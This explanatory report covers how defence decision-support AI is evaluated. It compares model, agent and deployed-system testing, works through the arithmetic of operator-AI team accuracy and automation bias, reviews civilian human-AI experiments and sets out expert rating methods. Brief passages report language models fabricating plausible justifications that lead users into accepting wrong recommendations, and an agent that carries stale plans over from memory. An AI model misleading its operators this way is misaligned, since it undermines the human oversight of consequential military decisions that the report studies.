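# Human evaluation and the human-AI interface in defence decision support, and their use alongside automated benchmarks

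## What defence decision support does and what can be evaluated

A decision support system is software that gives information, assessments or options to a person making a decision. Armed forces use such systems to summarise intelligence, analyse missions, draft plans and match weapons to targets. The value of the output depends partly on how the person deciding uses it, since an officer may ignore a good recommendation or correct a bad one before it does much harm. Evaluators can measure the software alone or together with the people who use it, and the two measurements can differ.

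Mission analysis is a typical task. In US joint doctrine it is the first step of planning at which a staff produces its own judgements. Working from a packet of documents, the staff has to state what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) contains ten synthetic packets modelled on real ones. Each holds ten to twelve documents, among them an intelligence summary, a country study, lists of the forces involved, legal annexes, the order from higher headquarters and the commander's initial guidance. Some of the reports are unconfirmed, and some of the figures conflict. The longest packet is 243,000 characters, about the length of a short novel.

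The staff uses this to write a brief of perhaps 3,000 words. The brief sets out the tasks the force must carry out (including those not stated in orders), the limits on what it may do, the facts the staff can rely on, the assumptions it has to make, the risks, and the information the commander still needs. It also restates the mission in a single sentence. Only after writing the brief does the staff draw up courses of action, which are candidate plans for the mission that the commander chooses between. A mistake in the brief can therefore affect every plan.

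With a decision support system, software drafts the brief or the courses of action from the packet. A staff officer checks and corrects the draft, and the commander decides.

One of the synthetic packets, Gulf Guardian, shows what the officer has to check for. It describes an invented crisis in Cuba, where the United States, without a United Nations mandate, has declared a no-fly zone to protect civilians. The staff also has instructions to plan for regime change, but may not act on those plans without a decision from the national leadership. A sound brief keeps the protection of civilians separate from the planning for regime change, because mixing them would support the Russian and Chinese charge that the first is a pretext for invasion. A draft can be fluent and accurate in every sentence and still fail to raise this risk with the commander.

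Systems of this general kind are in wide use in 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System merges intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had more than 100,000 US users by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Department of War is also developing Agent Network, which it announced in June in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its software agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders.

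### Operators, interfaces and tests

The officer who checks the draft is an operator, meaning a person who uses the system to do a task and whose own performance the evaluators measure. A rater scores an AI output without having to act on it. The same officer could fill either role at different times.

The interface is everything through which the person and the system affect each other: the display, explanations, confidence cues, timing, controls and the procedure for accepting or rejecting advice. In the mission analysis task, it matters whether each statement in the draft links to a document in the packet, and whether an unconfirmed report is still shown as unconfirmed on screen. It also matters whether the draft arrives two hours or ten minutes before the commander's briefing, and whether the officer signs off each part or approves the whole draft with one click.

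Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argued strongly to Congress in May that the interface matters. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he said that the world's best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" of slides, fragmented systems and analysts turning between eight disconnected screens. His office is responsible for Maven, and his testimony included no measurement that separates the models' contribution from the workflow's.

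Test and evaluation is the defence term for gathering evidence about a system and judging that evidence against stated criteria. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* gives its purposes as understanding systems, improving them and assuring that they are safe and fit for purpose. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which generates data about behaviour under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges that data against criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A force may field a system with known weaknesses because the need is urgent, or turn down one that passed its tests because it costs too much.

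An automated benchmark, one way to produce test data, is a fixed set of tasks that a rule or a model scores, with no person taking part in the run. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, which makes them attractive when a new model comes out every few weeks. The US standards agency NIST covers only this method in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). It recommends benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

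### The model, the agent and the deployed system

The meaning of a test result depends first on what was tested. Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus the software around it: memory, tools, and a control loop that breaks a task into steps. The deployed system is one or more agents together with their operators and the organisation they work in. In mission analysis, the three levels are as follows.

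| Object | In the staff task | Question | Who or what gives the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that receives the whole packet in one prompt | Does the brief contain what a competent staff would have put in it? | A rule, a model judge or expert raters |
| Agent | The model with document search, a memory of earlier sessions and planning tools | Does the software find the right documents, stay within its permissions and reach a sound plan on repeated runs? | Automated checks on outputs and logs, and testers who read the record of steps |
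| Deployed system | The software, the staff officer, the commander and the procedure that links them | Does the staff decide better or faster than it would without the software, and does it catch the software's errors? | Measurements of the operators' own work, and experts who judge the final decision |

The model judge in the first row is an AI model that replaces a human rater. It marks the output against a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements.

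Test results for a model do not automatically apply to an agent built on it. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that plans a campaign over an extended period. It keeps its planning history between sessions, delegates supply, strike options and intelligence collection to separate subsidiary agents, and combines their answers. Each output becomes the input to a later step, so small variations can accumulate. Because the stored history changes with use, the agent the staff uses today also differs slightly from the one a tester examined last week, even if nobody has changed the software.

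Adding people again changes what is being evaluated. A new system alters who decides what and who knows what within a headquarters. Richard and colleagues point out that this can change the human-machine team's performance while the technology stays the same. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly advises commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of person and machine as a single system within a given context.

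Suppose a model is given the full Gulf Guardian packet and writes a brief whose ninth paragraph warns against mixing civilian protection with regime change. On a benchmark, the brief earns credit for the warning. Now suppose the same model runs inside an agent that helped another planner sketch a landing operation the week before. The agent retrieves that sketch from memory and builds landing forces into the new courses of action, so the plan is wrong even though the model is as good as before. Or suppose the agent works properly, but fifteen minutes before the briefing the screen shows the officer a one-page summary that omits the ninth paragraph. The officer approves it, and the commander never hears of the problem.

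Conversely, a weaker model that often misses what matters might still serve the staff well if the procedure makes officers write down their own concerns before they open the draft. Without such a step, omissions are hard to catch because, unlike wrong sentences, they leave nothing in the draft to read. Omissions made up about six in ten of the failures that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recorded.

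NIST (2025) measured a divergence of this sort in a pilot on civilian tasks. It tested chat applications both with a fixed list of prompts and with people who used them for everyday purposes, and scored their risk from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest). A meal planner scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts and 2.80 with people. But an application meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot scored lower with the fixed prompts (2.29) than with people (4.29).

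Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the figure for human use includes questionnaire answers that the fixed prompts could not supply. But annotators also answered one identical question in both settings, whether the application had broken its rules about what to tell the user. On that question, the meal planner scored 5.33 with fixed prompts and 2.50 with people. The fixed prompts included nut allergies, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", so they may have been harder than what most people ask. These are example results from a small pilot, but they are enough to show that a model-level score can be too high or too low as a guide to use.

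Official schemes recognise these distinctions. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, lists four kinds of test and evaluation. AI model testing covers the model and its data. Systems integration testing covers the reliability, compatibility and security of the model within a larger system, which roughly matches the agent level. Human systems integration testing asks whether the capability helps people understand their situation, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. Operational testing puts the capability through representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries. A Pentagon guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), likewise includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test during development. (The office itself became the Super Intelligence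 Office in November 2026, as Military AI reported in *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).)

It is less clear whether practice follows the schemes. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that test and evaluation has focused on the performance and reliability of the technical artefact and neglected how it works with its operators.

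### Writing the standard, rating outputs and using the system

People can take part in an evaluation in three ways. They can set the standard by deciding what a good output must contain, rate outputs against that standard, or use the system to do the job while someone measures how well they do it. A term like "expert-validated" doesn't specify which of these the experts did.

MA-Bench involves experts in the first two ways. Planning experts wrote the packets and 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the briefs. Four credentialed planners then rated a sample of the models' briefs so that the developers could check a model judge against their ratings. The judge marked the rest. No planner wrote a brief for comparison or planned an operation using a model's brief. The scores therefore rank models against one another, but do not show whether a human staff would have done better or whether a staff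 officer would have noticed what the models left out.

The difference between rating a draft and using it is easy to underestimate, because the same experts can do both. A rater with a rubric knows what to look for. For example, the Gulf Guardian rubric has an item on keeping civilian protection separate from regime change, so raters check for that. An officer in the headquarters has a packet, a draft and a deadline but no rubric, and has to think of the issue unprompted, perhaps after reading ten pages that were right. Raters can establish that a draft contains an error, but measuring how often officers catch it requires watching them work.

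If a rubric leaves out a relevant consideration, a brief loses no marks for missing it, however carefully the raters work.

Evaluations also need to separate users' opinions from their performance. In the NIST pilot, people who tried the television application rated it as riskier than annotators who read the same kind of session afterwards (5.00 against 3.58), while people who tried the meal planner rated it as less risky than the annotators did (2.03 against 3.56). The two groups answered different questions, so neither group's ratings can be used to correct the other's. NIST also asked users in a questionnaire whether they trusted the application, but these ratings do not show whether users were right to trust it.

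### How much evaluation concerns defence

Few published benchmarks concern defence decision support. In December 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, searched the preprint repository arXiv for benchmark studies of language models. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* reports that the number of such studies grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. About 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. If that share holds for the final figure, there were about 160 defence studies, few of which would help an officer judge how well a model analyses a mission.

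The count is rough. CSIS calls it a simple search, and a search of public preprints misses classified work and vendors' unpublished work. It also predates MA-Bench, whose developers found no earlier expert rubric for operational planning. Still, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a similar shortage, finding that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. In Britain, the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announces a pilot platform on which suppliers can test their models against defence use cases.

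More benchmarks of that kind would fill the gap in evaluating models, and perhaps agents. CSIS also wants studies that compare the same task with and without AI, which would evaluate the deployed system. The documented methods for evaluating deployed systems are harder to judge. Richard and colleagues collected 240 test and evaluation practices, mainly from US, British and NATO sources, and used them to assess what testers can establish about agents. They left open whether a human operator can effectively supervise an agent, because answering that would require experiments with human subjects, and their collection did not include methods for such experiments.

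## Why a more accurate system can still produce worse decisions

A better model gives better advice, but operators still choose which advice to accept, and the interface influences that choice. If operators also check the advice less as the model improves, their decisions will improve less than the advice does.

Myke Cohen, who studies human-AI systems at the company Aptima, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026) that evaluators should treat the interaction between person and system as the basic unit of evaluation. He says benchmarks rarely capture how a model's errors compound with human biases. One of his examples is a display that reports 90 per cent confidence. An airport security officer might think that too low to let a bag through, while a triage clinician might think it implausibly high for a diagnosis.

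Cohen does not measure how much the interaction contributes to the result. Few people would dispute that a person's choices affect it, but two other premises are open to doubt. The first is that acceptance of advice varies enough to affect the result as much as the quality of the model does. The second is that people get worse at deciding which advice to accept as models improve.

### Team accuracy in a two-way choice

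Suppose an operator has to decide whether a radar track is hostile or not, and a system recommends an answer. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the recommendation is right, *a* the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and *r* the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. The accuracy of operator and system together is therefore

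T = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The system alone would score p, which equals p·a + p·(1 − a). Subtracting this from T shows that the team beats the system alone only when

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the operator corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the operator overrules good advice. The following example uses invented numbers.

| System alone (p) | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice rejected (r) | Errors corrected | Good advice overruled | Team (T) |
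|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.933 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.905 |

When a system is 90 per cent accurate and its operators catch a fifth of its errors but overrule one in twenty of its correct recommendations, the team is only 87.5 per cent accurate. With more discerning operators, the team reaches 93.3 per cent. If a 95 per cent accurate system replaces the old one, and its operators almost stop catching errors but still overrule some correct recommendations, the team is 90.5 per cent accurate. That is worse than the new system alone, and worse than the discerning operators managed with the old one.

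But it is still better than 87.5 per cent, because the less discerning operators were catching so few errors that catching fewer made little difference. If a stays the same while p rises from 0.90 to 0.95, decisions can get worse only if operators were catching nearly half of the errors to begin with. So a better model can produce worse decisions, but only where operators had been supervising it fairly well and then became less vigilant.

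The formula also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose every recommendation is to strike a target. Following a wrong one may kill civilians, while rejecting a right one may only let a target escape. Of all recommendations, the operators who score 87.5 per cent rightly reject 2 per cent and wrongly reject 4.5 per cent, which is 2.25 times as many. If following wrong advice is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, these operators do less harm than the system would alone, despite being less accurate.

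When there are more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with questions on which the AI had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly in only 28.9 per cent of cases. Overall, about 11 in 100 people who saw a wrong suggestion rejected it and found the right answer. A staff officer who rejects a bad course of action is in a similar position, because the officer must still find a better one.

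The formula also omits time. A team that reaches 93 per cent accuracy in two hours may be less useful to a commander than one that reaches 88 per cent in ten minutes.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated reliance

Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call these errors of commission and omission. An operator who approves a strike on a misidentified vehicle makes an error of commission, and one who misses an incoming aircraft because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission. If a missing alert counts as advice to do nothing, automation bias lowers r.

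Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice when it is right, which lowers a. Kahn and colleagues' example is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Cohen cites the same incident as a warning against trusting systems too much. Single accidents are hard to classify, so it is safer to count both kinds of error over many decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did so in a question-answering task and reports that people missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, while it misled them on 1.7 per cent.

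Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) traces the idea to a 2004 definition by Lee and See, in which trust should match what the system can objectively do. Matching trust to the system's average accuracy is not enough, because operators improve on the system only if they can tell which advice is more likely to be wrong. An operator who knows that a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and so accepts nine recommendations in ten at random, scores only 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), whereas accepting every recommendation would score 90 per cent.

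### Why operators may catch fewer errors as systems improve

Part of the explanation is that people are bad at staying vigilant for rare events, and errors become rarer as a system becomes more accurate. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain attention efficiently for hours. Workload and time pressure make the problem worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. A headquarters can easily meet all three conditions during an operation.

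Checking also takes effort, and it can be reasonable to do less of it when the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who receives a machine's signal about a candidate and can either follow it or make the effort to find out the truth. If the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value of a right decision, the recruiter checks only when the signal has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A useless machine leaves so much doubt that the recruiter always checks, and a perfect machine needs no checking, so in the model both lead to perfect decisions. Anything in between leads to some unchecked mistakes. This result assumes that checking always reveals the truth, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same problem arises when checking is imperfect.

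Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs for a job that needed mathematics. The applicants' measured mathematical ability determined the right answers. Recruiters had a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and they knew which. Those with higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with lower-quality AI, spent less time on each CV and were more likely to take the recommended candidate automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that seniority may not protect a staff from it.

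A good language model's errors can also be harder to see. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. As a model improves, its most obvious errors probably disappear first, leaving those a tired officer is least likely to notice.

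Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a mechanism that does not depend on inattention. Suppose a staff officer and an AI both predict an attack because both have used the same intelligence summary. If the officer treats the AI's agreement as confirmation, the officer counts the same evidence twice. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who ignores this overlap but otherwise gives the AI full weight can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable, once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. A person who discounts the AI somewhat can tolerate more overlap, so some distrust can be useful even when the AI is accurate enough to justify more trust.

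*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment close to the two-way choice above. The participants, 193 students and members of the public, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with up to a minute per mission. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. People with the more reliable aid tended to accept its wrong advice more often, so r fell, but their decisions were faster and more accurate overall. Dell'Acqua's result, in which accuracy itself fell, looks less common.

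### Evidence from civilian experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test. This meta-analysis statistically pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

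The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection used the same display for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate in each. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and more if they also overruled any of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

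The interface-centred view does not easily explain this, because the display was the same in both tasks and the difference was in how well people could do the task without help. Across all the experiments, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer also made no significant difference, and these are among the most studied interface features.

The design of the experiments may partly explain this result. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that in most of them participants never learned whether their answers were right. In experiments where the AI's advice came with explanations but participants got no such feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations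 and feedback, the estimate was a gain of 0.30, but it came from only 24 results and its range of uncertainty included zero. No study had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. If the finding holds, it suggests that operators can learn which advice to reject, provided they find out how their decisions turned out, which a planning staff may not do for weeks, if ever.

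Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the task between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. These associations don't establish cause, but they are more favourable to the interface than the 2024 results were.

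People working with an AI can outperform the AI alone, even when it is more accurate than they are without help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. They did worse than the AI on every requirement when they worked unaided, but generally did better than the AI alone when they had its help. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

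A medical trial showed a striking gap between models and their users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a randomised trial they ran at Oxford in 2024 with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

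Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group was no worse at choosing a response, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. The best model alone was 16 percentage points better than the worst at choosing a response, but none of the groups that used a model differed significantly from the control group on that measure.

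In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model, so much of the loss occurred before users had any good advice to accept. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. A benchmark supplies a well-formed case, but in real life somebody has to put the case together first, a difference that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the preformulation gap. Users then failed to pick out the good suggestions. About 34 per cent of the conditions that the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39 per cent of those in the users' final answers.

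The formula has another gap because it treats p as a property of the system. In the Oxford trial, p fell when people started asking the questions. Staff who load a whole packet of documents into a model avoid some of this problem, but an officer who types a question to a chat assistant during an operation has to decide what information to include.

The trial is also limited as evidence about armed forces. The participants were members of the public without special training, who were paid £2.25 to work through fictional illnesses, and the models are now more than two years old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on benchmarks, but leave open whether users would benefit.

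### When the model matters more

The opposing view is that models are becoming so much better than operators that human review will mostly add mistakes, and that effort should go into the model. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, operators who catch every error correct one case in a hundred, but they make the results worse overall if they also overrule slightly more than one in a hundred of its right recommendations. Even experts may not meet this standard. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. AI tools have also outscored human crews in battle-management experiments.

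Model quality also matters when accuracy is low. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research which found that an aid may be worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A better interface will not help such a system much.

Between these extremes the evidence conflicts. In the ChatBench experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 participants and found that AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. In their analysis, GPT-4o alone beat people using GPT-4o. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which extends the ChatBench results, found that people using GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. It also found that the large gap between the two models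 was much smaller once people used them, with GPT-4o raising people's performance by 24 points and Llama by 16. A buyer who looked only at the models' own scores would have expected a much bigger difference.

The benefit of improving the model or the operators' judgement depends on how accurate the system already is. For the operators who turned a 90 per cent system into an 87.5 per cent team, a perfect model would add only 7.5 points, because they would still overrule it one time in twenty. Perfect judgement would add 12.5 points, 8 from catching every error and 4.5 from never overruling good advice. With a 99 per cent system, the same operators would score 94.25 per cent. A perfect model or perfect error-catching would then each add less than one point, while never overruling good advice would add almost five. Neither a perfect model nor perfect judgement is attainable, but the comparison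 shows that as a system goes from moderately good to excellent, the interface's main job shifts from helping people notice errors to keeping them from rejecting correct advice. The exception is when following wrong advice is so harmful that catching a rare error outweighs many needless rejections.

It is therefore reasonable to claim that the interface matters as much as the model when the system is good but fallible and its users have information it lacks. The claim is weak where operators have nothing to add. Kong and colleagues conclude that an organisation should withhold an AI's advice from users when the AI is too weak, combine person and AI when it is moderately strong, and automate once it is strong enough.

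Armed forces often cannot take that last step because, as Cohen points out, legal and ethical constraints rule out fully automating consequential decisions in war. Where those constraints apply, a staff using the system should be compared with a staff working unaided, not with the system working alone. On that comparison, AI brought a clear average gain in the pooled experiments, although the Oxford trial shows that a particular system may bring none.

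## How experts rate AI outputs

Evaluators need to know the right answers to measure how often a system's advice is right. They can look these up for a CV or a multiple-choice question, but a mission analysis has no answer key, so they usually ask experts to read and score the output. The result then depends on who the experts were, what they read and how they scored it.

### Raters and tasks

Readers of a rating study need to know whether the raters understood the subject. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, three doctors scored 120 model answers about a rare disease of the optic nerves and spinal cord. The paper lists each doctor's degree, post, specialty and years in practice. The label "military expert" is much less informative, because it could describe a fighter pilot who knows little about supply.

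However, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better Together* that in many fields an expert's qualifications, experience and reputation are poor guides to the reliability of their judgements. They tested the rubric that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses to check the quality of US intelligence analysis. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays each scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from the raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of fifteen. Averaging helps because one rater's severity partly cancels out another's leniency.

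On those figures, one expert per output is too few, but armed forces may struggle to find more. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) ran a pilot study with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and describe the pool of people qualified for that work as extremely limited.

Evaluators also have to choose what the raters will read. For *SALUTE* (2026), a defence benchmark whose developers also trained their own model, two raters with defence experience scored answers to 100 open-ended questions drawn at random from the benchmark. Random selection stops developers from picking the questions their own model answers best, although the sample can only be as varied as the pool it comes from. Adding raters does not make up for having too few tasks, because even fifteen officers rating the same brief would show very little about how the model would handle another crisis, however well they established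 the quality of that brief.

### Hiding the source and choosing a scale

Raters who know which model wrote an answer may be influenced by its reputation. To avoid this, experts in *GDPval* (2025), which covers civilian occupations, ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a model or a professional had produced them. The doctors in the patient-education study did not know which model had written each answer, and each received the answers in a different random order. If the same model always came last, raters would be most tired when they scored its answers. Raters may still recognise a chat assistant by its style, so it is worth asking them afterwards to guess the source.

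The simplest scale, a rating from one to five, is quick to use, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Marcoci and colleagues used a four-level scale from poor to excellent, with a written description of each level, but some raters still had trouble telling fair from good.

Pairwise preference avoids this problem because raters only have to say which of two outputs is better. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two methods using the same experts, who judged paintings. The experts agreed more when they compared pairs, for every combination of painting type and criterion, and the advantage was largest for overall quality. But a preference does not show that either output is good enough. If two courses of action both ignore a minefield, raters will still prefer one of them. The method is also slow. Each comparison in GDPval took more than an hour on average, and ranking 20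 models on a single task takes 190 comparisons if every model is compared with every other.

Pass/fail items break the judgement of an output into smaller ones, such as whether a brief marks a report as unconfirmed. Raters can agree on these more easily, and a failed item shows the developer what to fix. But the items may miss whether a plan works as a whole. Evaluators in battle-management experiments have applied a broader verdict to plans, "viable and tactically valid". This covers the whole plan but combines two judgements, so when raters disagree, the scores don't show whether they disagreed about feasibility or tactics.

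### Training raters and settling disagreements

Training gives raters a shared understanding of the scale before they start. Marcoci and colleagues trained their raters for two hours. The raters studied the rubric, scored a sample report alone, agreed on a score in groups of three and then discussed the differences between groups. They repeated this with two more reports, then each scored a final one alone so that the facilitator could check whether they had converged. They seemed to have converged, but the reliability of a single rater in the study itself was still only 0.37.

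During the study, raters should work alone. If a colonel announces a score first, the captains may follow, and averaging the scores no longer cancels individual errors. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, recommends that AI evaluators adopt a procedure professional wargamers use to prevent this. Everyone estimates the odds that a move will succeed, and all reveal their estimates at once. The umpire records the spread and takes the median, so that one extreme estimate has little effect.

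Researchers turn differing scores into one in several ways. The SALUTE evaluation averaged them. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two raters scored 360 answers and differed on 125, mostly by a point or two on a 24-point scale. The researchers averaged the two scores for most of these but used a third rater's score for the 18 largest differences, so the third rater didn't have to read every answer.

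An average score can hide the most important information. If one planner gives a landing plan 5 for its boldness and another gives it 1 because the supplies would run out, the average of 3 reflects neither opinion and leaves out the supply problem, which a commander would want to know about. Publishing the individual scores and the raters' reasons keeps that information available.

### Agreement corrected for chance

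Raters will sometimes agree by luck, particularly on a pass/fail scale. Suppose two planners judge the same 100 items.

| | Planner B passes | Planner B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A passes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Planner A fails | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 items, so observed agreement is 0.70. But each planner passes 55 per cent of the items. If both had handed out passes at that rate without reading anything, they would both have passed an item 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the time and both failed it 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the time. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.505. Cohen's kappa compares the two figures:

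κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

The planners achieved about 39 per cent of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every output gets the same score. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters agreed on the clinical-risk score for 98.2 per cent of 110 medical answers, but kappa was only 0.49. This would happen, for example, if the raters gave 107 answers the usual score, agreed on one exception and disagreed on two. The agreement expected by chance would then be 0.964, and kappa would depend heavily on those last three answers. The study's uncertainty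 range for kappa is accordingly wide, from about −0.02 to 1. Reporting a table of counts like the one above, rather than a single agreement figure, lets readers see when this has happened.

### Reasons for low and high agreement

How much raters agree depends greatly on what they have to judge. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 for the four MA-Bench planners and 0.996 for the experts in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks. The MKA items concern computed values, required fields and explicit formatting rules, which leave little room for opinion.

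Low agreement between raters may mean that the rubric is vague. Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained that some criteria covered several things at once and others overlapped. Raters may also be tired or careless. Evaluators can check for this by including an output twice and seeing whether the rater gives it the same score both times. Epstein ran a similar check on AI judges that decided whether moves in a game succeeded. On a second run, the judges changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes when they set the odds freely, but only 3 to 6 per cent when they started from a rulebook figure. Inconsistency can therefore come from the instructions as well as from the judge.

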